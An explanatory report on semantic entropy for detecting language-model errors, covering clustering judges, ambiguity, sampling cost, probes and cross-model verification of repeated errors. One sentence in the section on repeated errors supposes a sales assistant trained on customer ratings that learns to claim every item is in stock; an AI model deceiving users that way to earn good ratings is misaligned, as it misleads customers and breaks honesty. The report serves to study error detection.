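McCabe and colleagues compared three automated methods of sorting answers by meaning with a human annotator's sorting. They used GPT-4 Turbo to help write 131 questions, each with several right answers, and had GPT-4o-mini answer each one 100 times. One method used GPT-4o-mini again to sort the answers, another used a small DeBERTa model that didn't see the question, and the third grouped answers whose embeddings were close together.

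The table covers the questions whose answers had more than one meaning. Pair agreement is the share of answer pairs on which the judge and the person agreed. Normalised mutual information compares the software's whole set of clusters with the person's. It is 1 if the two sets match exactly and near 0 if they are almost unrelated.

| Judge | Pair agreement | Normalised mutual information |
|---|---|---|
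| General language model | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| Small entailment model | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| Embeddings, distance cut-off 0.05 | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Embeddings, distance cut-off 0.10 | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| Embeddings, distance cut-off 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.27 |

The small entailment model did about as well as the general model on pairs of answers, but its clusters matched the human annotator's less closely. Embeddings did nearly as well as both models at the strictest cut-off and far worse at the loosest. The test doesn't settle which judge is best, because it used only one annotator and very short answers, and GPT-4o-mini was judging its own output.

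The best cut-off also varies between systems. Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, grouped answers in five languages if their cosine similarity was above 0.75, a cut-off they chose after native speakers evaluated the results. The strictest cut-off in the table corresponds to a similarity of 0.95. In *SINdex* (2025), cut-offs above 0.95 lowered the AUROC on TriviaQA because they separated paraphrases. These studies used different embedding models, which can give the same pair of answers different similarities.

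*Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) deals with this by tuning two clustering settings for each combination of model and dataset. It tries 450 pairs of values and keeps the pair with the highest AUROC. LLaMA 2 7B tended to need looser clusters than Falcon 7B. Calculating AUROC requires graded answers, so a method whose advantage was that it didn't need correct answers in advance now needs them for tuning.

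Entailment scores need a cut-off too. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) presents a model trained to score whether two answers state the same fact. Across 18 combinations of model and dataset, one measure built on these scores had an average AUROC of 0.656 with a cut-off of 0.3 and 0.751 with a cut-off of 0.7. That gap is almost as large as semantic entropy's lead over naive entropy in the *Nature* study. The researchers kept the default of 0.5 for their main results to avoid tuning the method on the test questions.

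How the check treats similarity can also change which questions reach a reviewer. Chen, Da and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, compared semantic entropy with a measure that estimates the number of meanings from graded similarities. They used each measure to select the most uncertain 10% of questions in a science dataset. Only about 24% of the questions selected with one measure were also selected with the other.

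### When several answers are right

Even when the answers are clustered correctly, the check can raise a false alarm if the question has more than one right answer. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) use the question "What is the name of one princess in Frozen?" They counted 188 mentions in Wikipedia that support Elsa and 91 that support Anna. A model that named the two in those proportions would have an entropy of 0.63, even though all its answers would be correct.

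A model that is guessing could have the same entropy as one whose answers match the true probabilities. Tomov and colleagues prove that no formula based only on the model's distribution of answers can always tell the two cases apart, because any such distribution perfectly matches one possible set of true probabilities and fits another badly. A better clustering model or a different entropy formula can't solve this, because neither supplies the missing information about the question.

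They then tested six models on 468 questions adapted from the MAQA dataset and 2,553 from AmbigQA, each with estimated probabilities for its right answers. Their score works like AUROC, with 0.5 as chance. Semantic entropy scored 0.73–0.91 on TriviaQA, where they assume each question has one right answer, but only 0.52–0.59 on the MAQA questions and 0.57–0.67 on those from AmbigQA.

These figures probably overstate the problem for a review team. Tomov and colleagues measured how far a model's probabilities were from the frequencies in Wikipedia. A model that always answered "Elsa" would count as badly wrong by that standard, although a reviewer would accept every answer.

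*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) tests whether the answers themselves are right. The researchers wrote 539 sets of three related questions. In each set, one question had a single right answer, one had several (such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War"), and one left out information needed to answer it. People checked every question, and five models answered them.

The study scores each method by its prediction rejection ratio, which is 0 if setting aside the most uncertain answers works no better than setting aside random ones, and 1 if the method ranks answers by uncertainty perfectly. Semantic entropy averaged 0.589 on questions with one right answer and 0.429 on those with several. It was still useful on the second kind, where it scored highest of the 16 methods. Verbalized confidence, where the model states how sure it is, fell from 0.611 to 0.262.

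### When the question is unclear

An ambiguous question can raise a false alarm if the model switches between readings, or hide a problem if it doesn't. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, give the example "How many levels are there in Pac-Man?" Valid answers include 256 (the total) and 21 (the number before the difficulty stops rising). An error predictor that used only semantic entropy put the chance of an error at 73.8%.

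*Why Don't You Know?* includes a third version of each question that is deliberately unclear, as "When did the bridge open?" would be without the bridge's name. The models almost never asked what the user meant. They usually chose one reading and answered consistently, so their uncertainty scores were lower than for wrong answers to clear questions. When the researchers mixed these questions with the single-answer ones and counted any direct answer to an unclear question as wrong, semantic entropy's ratio fell from 0.589 to 0.444.

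*MAQA* (2024) found that AUROC fell more on questions with several right answers than on ambiguous ones. This may be because a model can use the same reading of an ambiguous question in every sample, so its answers agree as they would on a question with one right answer.

Staliūnaitė and colleagues tried to reduce false alarms by training a second model to estimate whether a question is ambiguous. For Qwen3-14B, this raised semantic entropy's rejection ratio from 0.421 to 0.513 on AmbigQA and from 0.641 to 0.759 on TriviaQA, where about 16% of questions are ambiguous. A version of the method lowered the predicted chance of an error on the Pac-Man question to 0.0%.

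Better detection of ambiguity probably did not produce most of the gain on TriviaQA. The researchers had a Qwen model label each TriviaQA question as ambiguous or not, and using those labels instead of the second model's estimates raised the ratio only to 0.673. Those estimates were also weak, with an AUROC of 0.62 for identifying the questions labelled ambiguous. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest that a graded estimate carries more information than a yes-or-no label. But they chose their settings on the same questions they used for the final scores, which can inflate the results.

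### What to test before relying on the clusters

Farquhar and colleagues strongly recommend checking real examples from the intended use. A team could take pairs of answers that its software merged and pairs that it separated, and have people judge whether each difference would matter to a user. The sample should include questions that passed the check, since wrong merges there would otherwise go unnoticed. It should also be large enough to give a useful estimate of the error rate. If people find 16 wrong merges in 200 pairs, the true rate could plausibly be from 5% to 13%.

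If the team has already graded the individual samples, a quicker test is to count the clusters that contain both right and wrong answers. Each one points to a wrong merge or a grading mistake, but this test can't find merges between two different wrong answers. Another easy test is to shuffle the samples and group them again. If the clusters change with the order, the judge is inconsistent.

A team that tunes a cut-off should choose it on one set of questions and measure the results on another. It should also repeat the test when it changes the model, the language or the usual length of the answers.

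The test questions should include unclear ones and ones with several right answers, in roughly the proportions that users ask them. The team can then calculate the false-positive rate for each type. If "name one" questions cause most of the false alarms, it would be better to handle them separately, for example by checking each answer against a list of acceptable ones. Raising the threshold for all questions would also let more real errors through. For unclear questions, the service can ask the user what they meant before drawing samples.

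## How much does the check cost?

For a short answer, semantic entropy takes about ten times as much computing as answering the question once. Five samples often detect errors almost as well as ten, and some newer methods need only the answer the user sees. Whether the check is worth running depends on the alternative, which may be to use a person's time or call a larger model.

### Counting samples and comparisons

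In the *Nature* study's setup, the model writes eleven answers to each question, made up of ten samples and the low-temperature answer. The software compares each new sample with one representative of each existing cluster, so the number of comparisons depends on how much the samples disagree. If all ten agree, they form one cluster and need nine comparisons. If all ten differ, the second sample needs one comparison, the third needs two, and so on up to nine for the tenth, for a total of 45. Each comparison tests entailment in two directions, so the software makes between 18 and 90 calls to the entailment model. It can make fewer if it skips the second direction whenever the first fails.

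The maximum number of comparisons grows faster than the number of samples, reaching 190 for 20 samples. Farquhar and colleagues say in their blog post that with few samples the actual growth is fairly close to linear. They estimate that the whole check takes "in the ballpark of 10x" the compute of a plain answer, and argue that the extra reliability will often be worth a few pennies per question. Ciosek and colleagues at Spotify call ten samples "prohibitively expensive in many practical cases".

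The cost depends heavily on the length of each sample. Kossen and colleagues found that asking for a full sentence instead of the briefest possible answer increased the number of generated tokens about sixfold, so sampling short answers is an easy way to save money. A model that reasons at length before it answers has to repeat that reasoning for every sample, which makes the check much more expensive. Drawing ten samples doesn't have to make the user wait ten times as long, however, because a server can draw them in parallel.

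Checking long text takes many more calls. The claim-by-claim procedure samples 18 answers per claim. The biographies that Farquhar and colleagues checked had about seven claims each, so one biography needs roughly 130 sampled answers, plus about 14 calls to write the questions and one to list the claims. Each answer is only a few words long, so the amount of text is smaller than the number of calls suggests. If the answers averaged 15 characters, they would total about 1,900 characters, a little over four times the length of an average biography in the study. But each call also has to process the user's request and the preceding text.

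### What fewer samples miss

If a meaning has probability p, the chance that it doesn't appear in any of n samples is (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Samples | Misses a 10% meaning | Misses a 30% meaning | Misses a 50% meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81% | 49% | 25% |
| 5 | 59% | 17% | 3% |
| 10 | 35% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 12% | 0.1% | Almost never |

If a model gives a particular meaning in 10% of its answers, it takes 29 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing that meaning at least once. Missing it often does little harm, because a model that gives the right answer the other 90% of the time will probably deliver the right answer. Missing it does more harm if the rare meaning is the right one, since the samples may then all agree on the same error.

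Experiments suggest that most of the benefit comes from the first five samples. Ciosek and colleagues tested discrete semantic entropy on twelve combinations of model and dataset, and its AUROC averaged 0.677 with two samples and 0.765 with five. For one of their models, Mistral Small, the token probabilities of a single low-temperature answer detected errors better than semantic entropy from two samples on three of the four datasets. With five samples, semantic entropy was better on all four.

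In *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026), Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan of Cisco tested three sample sizes on the same 250 math problems. The AUROC was 0.791 with three samples, 0.865 with five and 0.862 with ten. They found that repeating a run with fresh samples could change an AUROC by about 0.04. The gain from three to five samples is larger than that, and the difference between five and ten is negligible.

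*HEDGE* (2025), a study of questions about images, found that gains levelled off later, at 10 to 15 samples. Further samples rarely added more than 0.01 or 0.02. But the researchers also added distorted copies of the image as they increased the number of samples, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of sampling.

### Estimating the meanings that didn't appear

Ecologists have a similar problem when they catch a few animals and want to know how many species they missed. Their solution is to count the species seen only once. If many species appear once, there are probably others that haven't appeared at all. McCabe and colleagues apply this idea to meanings. If f₁ of the n samples have a meaning that no other sample shares, the estimated share of the model's answers covered by the meanings seen so far is:

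Seen share = 1 − f₁/n

In the bridge example, 1937 was the only year that appeared just once in the ten samples, so the seen share is 0.9. The Chao–Shen estimator, named after two statisticians, multiplies each cluster's share by this number to get qᵢ and then calculates:

H = −Σ qᵢ ln qᵢ / [1 − (1 − qᵢ)ⁿ]

The divisor is the chance that a meaning with probability qᵢ appears at least once. It is smallest for rare meanings, so dividing by it gives them extra weight to make up for other rare meanings absent from the samples. This raises the bridge score from 0.898 to 1.057.

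The correction can change the order of a review queue. Ten samples split 8, 1, 1 have a plain entropy of 0.639, slightly below the 0.693 of an even split between two answers. After the correction, the 8, 1, 1 split scores 1.000, while the even split stays at 0.694 because neither of its answers appeared only once. The correction therefore also increases the effect of clustering mistakes on the score. If the software wrongly separates one of ten matching answers, the plain entropy is 0.325 and the corrected entropy is 0.526.

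If every sample has a different meaning, the seen share is zero and the formula doesn't work. McCabe and colleagues solve this with a second estimate of the number of meanings, based on graded similarities between the answers. Their hybrid method uses the larger of the two estimates, or only the similarity-based one if every sample has a different meaning.

Tests of the hybrid covered five models and four datasets, with the semantic entropy of 100 samples as the reference. With ten samples, the hybrid was closer to the reference than the plain discrete score and the Chao–Shen estimator in all 20 combinations of model and dataset. For Llama-3.1-8B on the life-science questions in BioASQ, the mean squared error was 1.68 for the plain score, 1.06 for Chao–Shen and 0.80 for the hybrid.

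The hybrid also ranked above the other entropy estimators at detecting wrong answers. The estimated number of meanings, used without any entropy calculation, did at least as well and was among the three best methods. *Mind the Unseen Mass* (Pan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) combines the same two kinds of evidence differently. Its method's advantage was largest with very few samples and shrank as the number grew.

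None of this makes much difference when all the samples agree. No meaning appears only once, so the Chao–Shen score stays at zero however few samples the software draws.

### Stopping early

Ciosek and colleagues treat the entropy as unknown and track their uncertainty about it. Suppose a question has two possible meanings and, before sampling, every split between them is equally plausible. The expected entropy is then 0.50. It falls to 0.46 after two samples that agree, and to 0.25 after ten. Discrete semantic entropy would be zero in both cases, even though ten matching answers are much stronger evidence than two.

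The full method uses 200 training prompts to estimate how many different meanings the answers to a question tend to have, instead of assuming a fixed number. These prompts don't need correct answers. The method also uses the probability of each sampled wording, so it can work from a single sample. For example, if the model gave its first answer a probability of 0.98, the entropy must be low. The software keeps sampling until the variance of its entropy estimate falls below a chosen limit, so harder questions get more samples.

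The next table averages their results over the twelve combinations, with the same number of samples for every question.

| Samples per question | Discrete semantic entropy | Bayesian estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.677 | 0.749 |
| 5 | 0.765 | 0.781 |

The Bayesian estimate is much better with two samples and slightly better with five. Ciosek and colleagues report in their preprint that their approach needed 59% as many samples as the original method for the same AUROC, and in the abstract of the journal version they report 53%. A team that now draws ten samples could therefore expect to need five or six, if it has access to its model's token probabilities.

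A simpler rule would be to draw three samples and continue to ten only if they disagree. If the first three agree on 60% of questions, the average is 5.8 samples per question. But a model that is evenly split between two answers will give the same one three times in a row a quarter of the time, and the software would then stop too soon.

### Predicting the score in one pass

Kossen and colleagues avoid repeated sampling by predicting semantic entropy from the model's hidden states. Their semantic entropy probe is a logistic regression, the same type of classifier that the *Nature* study trained to predict correctness. They had the model answer each training question once and saved the hidden state from one layer. They then drew ten more samples, computed the discrete semantic entropy and labelled the question "high" or "low", using the cut-off that kept scores within each group closest together.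 Finally, they trained the probe to predict the label from the hidden state.

Training the probe requires ten sampled answers per question, but it doesn't require knowing the correct answers. After that, the probe needs only the hidden state from a single answer, so it adds almost no computation. It can also work from the last token of the question, before the model has written anything. That version was slightly less accurate, but a service could use it to send a question straight to a person without generating an answer first.

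The probes predicted high or low entropy with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and dataset. Some of the highest figures came from BioASQ, which has many yes-or-no questions. Such questions usually have low entropy because they have few possible answers, so a probe could score well on BioASQ just by recognising the question type.

A separate experiment gives better evidence that the probes detect uncertainty. Kossen and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B passages that contained the answers to TriviaQA questions. The model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions fell too, although its training data included no questions with passages.

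The researchers tested the probes on unfamiliar material by training them on three datasets and using them to detect wrong answers in a fourth. Their AUROC was 0.02 to 0.11 higher than that of probes trained directly on correctness. When the training and test questions came from the same dataset, the two kinds of probe were about equally good. Sampling-based semantic entropy detected errors better than either kind, so using the probes sacrifices some accuracy to save a lot of computation. *SEReDeEP* (2025) makes the same trade-off, using these probes to detect errors when a model answers from retrieved documents.

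A team that uses probes needs access to the model's hidden states, which rules out most commercial services, and has to train a new probe for each model. A probe is trained to predict semantic entropy, so there is no reason to expect it to flag errors that semantic entropy misses.

Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, propose a one-pass method that uses token probabilities instead. At each step, the software computes the entropy of the probabilities for the next token. It then compares the average and the maximum over the answer with token entropies from a reference set of correct answers:

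CES = √[F(average entropy) × F(maximum entropy)]

CES stands for Calibrated Entropy Score, and F gives the share of reference tokens with an entropy at or below a given value. If an answer's average entropy is higher than that of 60% of the reference tokens and its maximum is higher than that of 98%, the score is 0.77. Including the maximum helps when a model is unsure of only one word. For example, adding predictable words about the bridge to "It opened in 1931" would lower the average but not the maximum, which occurs at the year.

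The researchers tested CES on ten models, including GPT-4.1, and eight sets of questions. It did better than the other one-pass methods that need only token probabilities, and they found no statistically significant difference between it and methods that draw several samples. That is impressive for a method that generates only one answer. But high token entropy can also mean that the model had several ways to phrase the same fact, which is the problem semantic entropy was designed to solve. A team should compare CES with semantic entropy on its own questions, especially if the answers are long or loosely worded.

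### Calling a larger model instead of a person

A service can also use disagreement among a small model's answers to decide when to pass a question to a larger model. Pishehvar and colleagues tested this with the 1-billion- and 12-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 3. The small model answered each question ten times. The software extracted the final answers, grouped them by meaning and calculated the discrete semantic entropy.

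On 250 math problems from GSM8K, entropy detected the small model's errors with an AUROC of 0.871. To test whether entropy measured anything more than a problem's difficulty, the researchers also ranked the problems by the number of calculations in the reference solution. That ranking had an AUROC of only 0.649, even though it used information from the solution, which a real service wouldn't have.

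They ran the same comparison on 96 synthetic arithmetic problems, measuring difficulty as the number of digits times the number of operations. Simple software can calculate this from the question at no cost.

| Test | Semantic entropy | Difficulty alone | Is difficulty known in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 250 problems | 0.871 | 0.649 | No |
| GSM8K, 150 other problems | 0.863 | 0.621 | No |
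| Synthetic arithmetic, first run | 0.830 | 0.839 | Yes |
| Synthetic arithmetic, second run | 0.867 | 0.830 | Yes |

The free rule matched the AUROC of 0.830 that the researchers had at first accepted as a positive result. Few studies of semantic entropy include a control of this kind, so some reported AUROCs may partly reflect differences in difficulty that a cheaper rule could detect. A review team can run a similar control by ranking questions by length, topic or type before paying for any samples.

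Entropy was worse at predicting whether the larger model would help, with an AUROC of 0.734 on GSM8K. The small model's samples contain little information about what the larger model knows, and both models were wrong on 43% of the problems. In a small trial on PopQA, a set of questions about obscure facts, both models failed on 72% of the questions. A person can look up a fact that neither model knows, so the 0.871 figure is more relevant to human review.

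Routing by entropy improved accuracy on GSM8K. The small model got 37.2% of the problems right and the large one 48.4%. When the software sent the 56% of problems with the highest entropy to the large model, accuracy was 52.8%, compared with 43.5% when it sent the same number at random. The combination beat the large model because it kept some correct answers from the small one on problems that the large one got wrong.

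The cost is a separate question. Let one answer from the small model cost 1 unit and one from the large model cost γ units. If the software draws k samples for every question and sends a share r of the questions to the large model, the average cost per question is k + rγ. Sending everything to the large model costs γ. Routing is therefore cheaper only if:

k + rγ < γ, so γ > k / (1 − r)

If the small model generates ten samples per question and 10% of questions are sent on to the large model, routing saves money only if the large model costs more than 11.1 times as much per answer as the small one. If 56% are sent on, the large model must cost about 23 times as much. Pishehvar and colleagues estimate the ratio at 12, based on the number of parameters. At that ratio, routing with ten samples and sending on 56% of questions costs 16.7 times as much per question as a single small-model answer,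 which is 39% more than using the large model every time.

Using fewer samples changes the result. The table shows some of the settings tried in a later run. The combined score adds the small model's token probabilities to the entropy.

| Method | Samples | Sent to the large model | Accuracy | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model only | 0 | 100% | 48.4% | 12.0 |
| Entropy | 10 | 55% | 51.2% | 16.6 |
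| Entropy | 5 | 55% | 52.0% | 11.6 |
| Combined score | 5 | 40% | 50.8% | 9.8 |
| Combined score | 3 | 70% | 50.0% | 11.4 |

With five samples, the combined score cut the cost by 18% and was slightly more accurate than the large model (52.0% versus 48.4%). These gains are uncertain. The difference in accuracy is only nine correct answers on 250 problems, and the researchers compared thresholds on the same problems they used to measure accuracy. The cost formula also leaves out comparing the samples, and the number of parameters is only a rough guide to what a model costs to run.

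The researchers also tried replacing live sampling with stored results for 150 problems, looking up the problems most similar to each new question. This lowered the cost to 6.8 units, but the AUROC for detecting the small model's errors fell to 0.607. Producing the stored results cost 3,300 units, so the method would become cheaper than always using the large model only after about 635 questions.

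### Sampling cost and reviewer time

When a person reviews the answers, sampling usually costs less than the review. Suppose a reviewer costs $40 an hour and takes three minutes per answer, so each review costs $2. If one model answer costs $0.002 and the check costs ten times that, checking 1,000 questions costs $20.

In the earlier example of 1,000 answers with 300 errors, reviewers read 325 flagged answers and found 185 errors. Their time would cost $650 and the check $20. To find 185 errors by reading answers at random, they would have to read about 617, which would cost $1,234. The check therefore saves $564.

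With the same reviewers, the check would cost as much as it saves if one model answer cost about 6 cents. Many short answers cost far less, but a long report or an hour of work by an AI agent can cost far more. If one answer cost $0.50, the check would cost $5 per question, and having a person read every answer at $2 each would be cheaper.

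## Why does the check miss errors that a model repeats, and what can catch them?

If a model gives the same wrong answer in every sample, its semantic entropy is zero, as it is for a right answer that never varies. The score depends only on how much the model's answers differ, so changing the threshold or drawing more samples doesn't help. To catch repeated errors, a team needs other evidence, which it can get by consulting another model, rewording the question or looking up the answer. Experiments show that each of these methods finds some repeated errors and misses others.

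### Why more samples don't help

Suppose a model always says that the capital of Australia is Canberra, which is right, and always says that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, which is false. All the samples for each question fall into one meaning cluster, so both answers have a semantic entropy of −1 × ln 1 = 0. Majority share and graded measures such as Kernel Language Entropy don't distinguish the two either, because they also use only the model's answers. In a queue sorted by any of these scores, both answers would be together at the bottom.

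More samples give a better estimate of how often the model gives each answer, but they don't show which answer is right. If a model answers a question wrongly 98% of the time and correctly 2% of the time, ten samples will all be wrong in 82% of cases. With 100 samples, the right answer will probably appear at least once, and the entropy will be about 0.10. But a question that the model gets right 98% of the time also scores about 0.10, so a threshold low enough to flag the error would flag that question too.

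A more refined estimator can make this problem worse. The Bayesian estimate of semantic entropy that Ciosek and colleagues proposed falls with every matching sample, so a repeated error looks safer the more the software samples.

### What makes a model repeat an error?

Farquhar and colleagues argue that repeated errors with different causes need separate treatment, even though they look alike. If web pages repeat a misconception more often than they correct it, the model may learn to give the misconception a very high probability, and random samples will rarely differ from it. Faulty reasoning can also produce the same error repeatedly. For example, a model that treats a 20% rise followed by a 20% fall as no change (it is a 4% loss) will make that mistake in every sample.

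A model can also deceive consistently. For example, a sales assistant trained on customer ratings might learn to say that every item is in stock, and resampling would produce the same claim.

The order of the options in a multiple-choice test can also make a model's samples agree. Kaihua Ding shuffled the options of 48 GPQA questions for *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* GPT-4.1-mini's majority answer had the same content in every order for only 35% of the questions, compared with 56% for GPT-4.1. Both models picked D only about 15% of the time, although it was the right answer a quarter of the time. So ten samples may all choose B partly because of its position in the list. A service can easily address this by shuffling the options before each sample, so that a preference for a position shows up as disagreement.

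### Repeated errors and model size

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how common repeated errors are and how well existing methods detect them. They took each model's top-choice answer at temperature 0 and then drew 15 samples at temperature 0.5. They counted a wrong top-choice answer as a repeated error only if all 16 answers had the same meaning, judged by two-way entailment. If even one sample differed in meaning, they called the error inconsistent, which corresponds to an arbitrary error.

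The rule is strict, but the low temperature makes it easier to meet. Suppose a question has two possible one-token answers, and at temperature 1 the model gives the wrong one a probability of 90%, so the chance that 15 samples are all wrong is 21%. At temperature 0.5, those probabilities rise to 98.8% and 83%. Some of the errors that Tan and colleagues classed as repeated would therefore vary in a check that samples at temperature 1, as the *Nature* study did. Temperature makes little difference if the model already gives the wrong answer a probability of 99.9%.

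The researchers counted both types of error in five Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and four Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion. The questions came from TriviaQA and from SciQ, a set of science questions. Arbitrary errors fell sharply as the models got larger, while repeated errors stayed about level or rose slightly. Larger models made fewer errors overall, but a larger share of their errors were repeated.

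Tan and colleagues don't identify a definite cause, but suggest misconceptions in the training data or biases from later training. Another possibility is that larger models give consistent answers to questions that smaller models answer differently from sample to sample. This would turn some arbitrary errors into correct answers and others into repeated errors. Total counts can't show whether that happened, because they don't track individual questions across models.

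### How much worse is detection?

For the detection tests, Tan and colleagues built two sets of answers for each combination of model and dataset. In one set, all the wrong answers were repeated errors; in the other, they were all arbitrary errors. The two sets had the same number of wrong answers and the same number of right ones.

Matching the numbers of arbitrary and repeated errors matters for methods that learn from graded examples. A classifier trained on 1,000 arbitrary errors and only 200 repeated ones might do worse on the repeated ones just because it had fewer examples of them. Semantic entropy needs no training, so for this method the main benefit is separate results for each kind of error.

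The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, then averages across both datasets and four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

| Method | Llama on SciQ, arbitrary | Llama on SciQ, repeated | Average, arbitrary | Average, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.882 | 0.461 | 0.882 | 0.463 |
| Token probabilities | 0.819 | 0.633 | 0.754 | 0.563 |
| P(True) | 0.763 | 0.625 | 0.788 | 0.664 |
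| Hidden-state probe, trained on the other dataset | 0.908 | 0.729 | 0.886 | 0.749 |
| Hidden-state probe, trained on the same dataset | 0.925 | 0.792 | 0.909 | 0.807 |

Of the three methods that need no training, semantic entropy was the best at detecting arbitrary errors and the worst at detecting repeated ones. In six of the eight combinations, its AUROC for repeated errors was below 0.5, so a reviewer who read the highest-entropy answers first would have reached those errors later than one who read in random order.

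The AUROC can fall below 0.5 because right answers sometimes vary. A repeated error with zero entropy ties with right answers that also score zero and ranks below all the others. If all the repeated errors scored zero, an AUROC of 0.461 would mean that 92% of the right answers did too. In two combinations the AUROC was slightly above 0.5, so some repeated errors there must have had a positive score. This could happen if the ten samples used to compute the entropy weren't among the 15 used to classify the error.

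The overall AUROC therefore depends heavily on the share of errors that the model repeats. With the Llama figures for SciQ, semantic entropy would have an AUROC of 0.78 if a quarter of the errors were repeated, and 0.67 if half were. The check could become less useful on a more accurate model if a larger share of that model's errors were repeated, even if the check detected each type of error as well as before.

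The hidden-state probes detected repeated errors better than the other methods did, but they were still worse at detecting repeated errors than arbitrary ones. Tan and colleagues conclude that a model's internal states may not contain enough information to distinguish its repeated errors from its correct answers.

### Using a second model to check the answer

A second model may not make the same mistake. Among the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error, Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same error on only 9.6%. A second model closer in size to Qwen might share more of its errors, since Llama is five times as large and has probably learned many facts that Qwen hasn't. Llama also wasn't necessarily right on the other 90.4%, because it could have given a different wrong answer or answered inconsistently.

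Tan and colleagues used this difference between models to build a cross-model probe. The second model, called the verifier, doesn't answer the question. It processes the question together with the first model's answer, and the software records one of its hidden states. A small neural network, trained on graded answers, turns that hidden state into an error score, s_V. Another network does the same with a hidden state from the first model to produce s_M. The final score is a weighted average:

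Score = (1 − λ) × s_M + λ × s_V

The researchers chose the weight λ, between 0 and 1, by testing different values on a separate set of questions. Adding the verifier raised the average AUROC for repeated errors from 0.807 to 0.864 when the training and test questions came from the same dataset. When they came from different datasets, it rose from 0.749 to 0.828. For Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, the AUROC rose from 0.792 to 0.866 in the first case and from 0.729 to 0.829 in the second.

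Tan and colleagues also compared four verifiers on Qwen2.5-7B's repeated errors in SciQ. The probe on Qwen2.5-7B's own hidden states had an AUROC of 0.825.

| Verifier | Weight on the verifier (λ) | Verifier's probe alone | Both probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.25 | 0.813 | 0.836 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.50 | 0.813 | 0.845 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.85 | 0.874 | 0.879 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.00 | 0.869 | 0.869 |

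The small verifiers helped a little, and the one from a different family helped more. With the large ones, nearly all the weight went to the verifier, so most of the gain came from using a more capable model to judge the answer. Teams that rely on a commercial service could train a verifier's probe on an open-weight model, because it needs only the text of the answer and not the hidden states of the model they are checking. They would still need graded answers that include plenty of repeated errors, which a consistency check can't help them find.

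Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, avoid the training step. Their software has the verifier process the answer once and records the probability p_v that it gives to each of the answer's T tokens. Cross-model perplexity is then:

CMP = exp[−(1/T) × Σ ln p_v(token)]

For a one-token answer, a probability of 0.8 gives a perplexity of 1.25, and a probability of 0.05 gives 20. In one example, Llama-3-8B gives 1942 as the year the United States entered the Second World War. The correct year is 1941, so Qwen2.5-7B gives "1942" a low probability, and the resulting high perplexity flags the answer.

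On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, this score had an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own token entropy. When Qwen2.5-7B checked OLMo-7B, the figures were 0.90 and 0.50. But the method didn't always help on trivia. When Qwen2.5-7B checked Llama-3-8B's answers to TriviaQA questions that came with passages, cross-model perplexity had an AUROC of 0.77, lower than the 0.89 for Llama's own perplexity.

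Gorbett and Jana acknowledge that semantic entropy can have a higher AUROC than their method, but with 10 to 100 times the computation. They tested all errors together, so their results don't show how many repeated errors a verifier would catch. A right answer can also have high perplexity if its wording differs from what the verifier would generate, so the method works better for short answers.

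### Comparing answers from several models

A service can also have several models answer the question and compare what they say. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, combine this comparison with the usual one between a model's own samples:

Own disagreement = 1 − average similarity among the model's own samples

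Total = 1 − average similarity between its samples and those of the whole group of models

Cross-model term = total − own disagreement

Suppose a model gives 1931 as a bridge's opening year in every sample, so its own disagreement is zero. The software compares it with four other models, one of which also gives 1931 every time while the other three always give different years. If different years have a similarity of 0, the average similarity is 0.25, so the disagreement between models is 0.75, and so is the total. The answer would pass a check based on semantic entropy alone but would be flagged for review based on the total score. If all four other models also gave 1931, the total would be zero, so an error shared by all five would pass, just as an error repeated by one model passes the semantic entropy check.

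The researchers tested five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten sets of tasks. To keep the number of samples equal, they compared two answers from each of the five models with ten answers from one. The total score had a higher average AUROC on every set. The gain was 0.15 on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, and 0.14 on CoQA. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

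They also looked at the 5% of answers with the least disagreement among a model's own samples. Within this group, wrong answers had a significantly higher cross-model term than right ones. This result is the most relevant to repeated errors, because a check on one model's samples would have passed nearly all of these answers. It also counts against a design that saves queries by consulting other models only when the first model's samples disagree.

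The improvement in the delivered answers was smaller. When the researchers set aside the most uncertain fifth of the HotpotQA answers, accuracy on the rest was 69.2% with the total score and 66.2% with own disagreement. On TriviaQA, the figures were 70.2% and 69.0%.

Comparing models creates false alarms when the first model is right and the others are wrong. Hamidieh and colleagues found that the cross-model term worked best on datasets where the models tended to get the same questions right. It worked poorly on news summaries because the models could write many different valid summaries.

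Gains were also small on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. With a fifth of the answers set aside, accuracy was 73% using the total score and 75% using own disagreement, although the total score did better on average across all cut-offs. Hamidieh and colleagues attribute the small gains to questions with several valid answers. Another possible reason is that the models had all learned the same misconceptions, so their agreement hid the errors.

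### How often do different models share an error?

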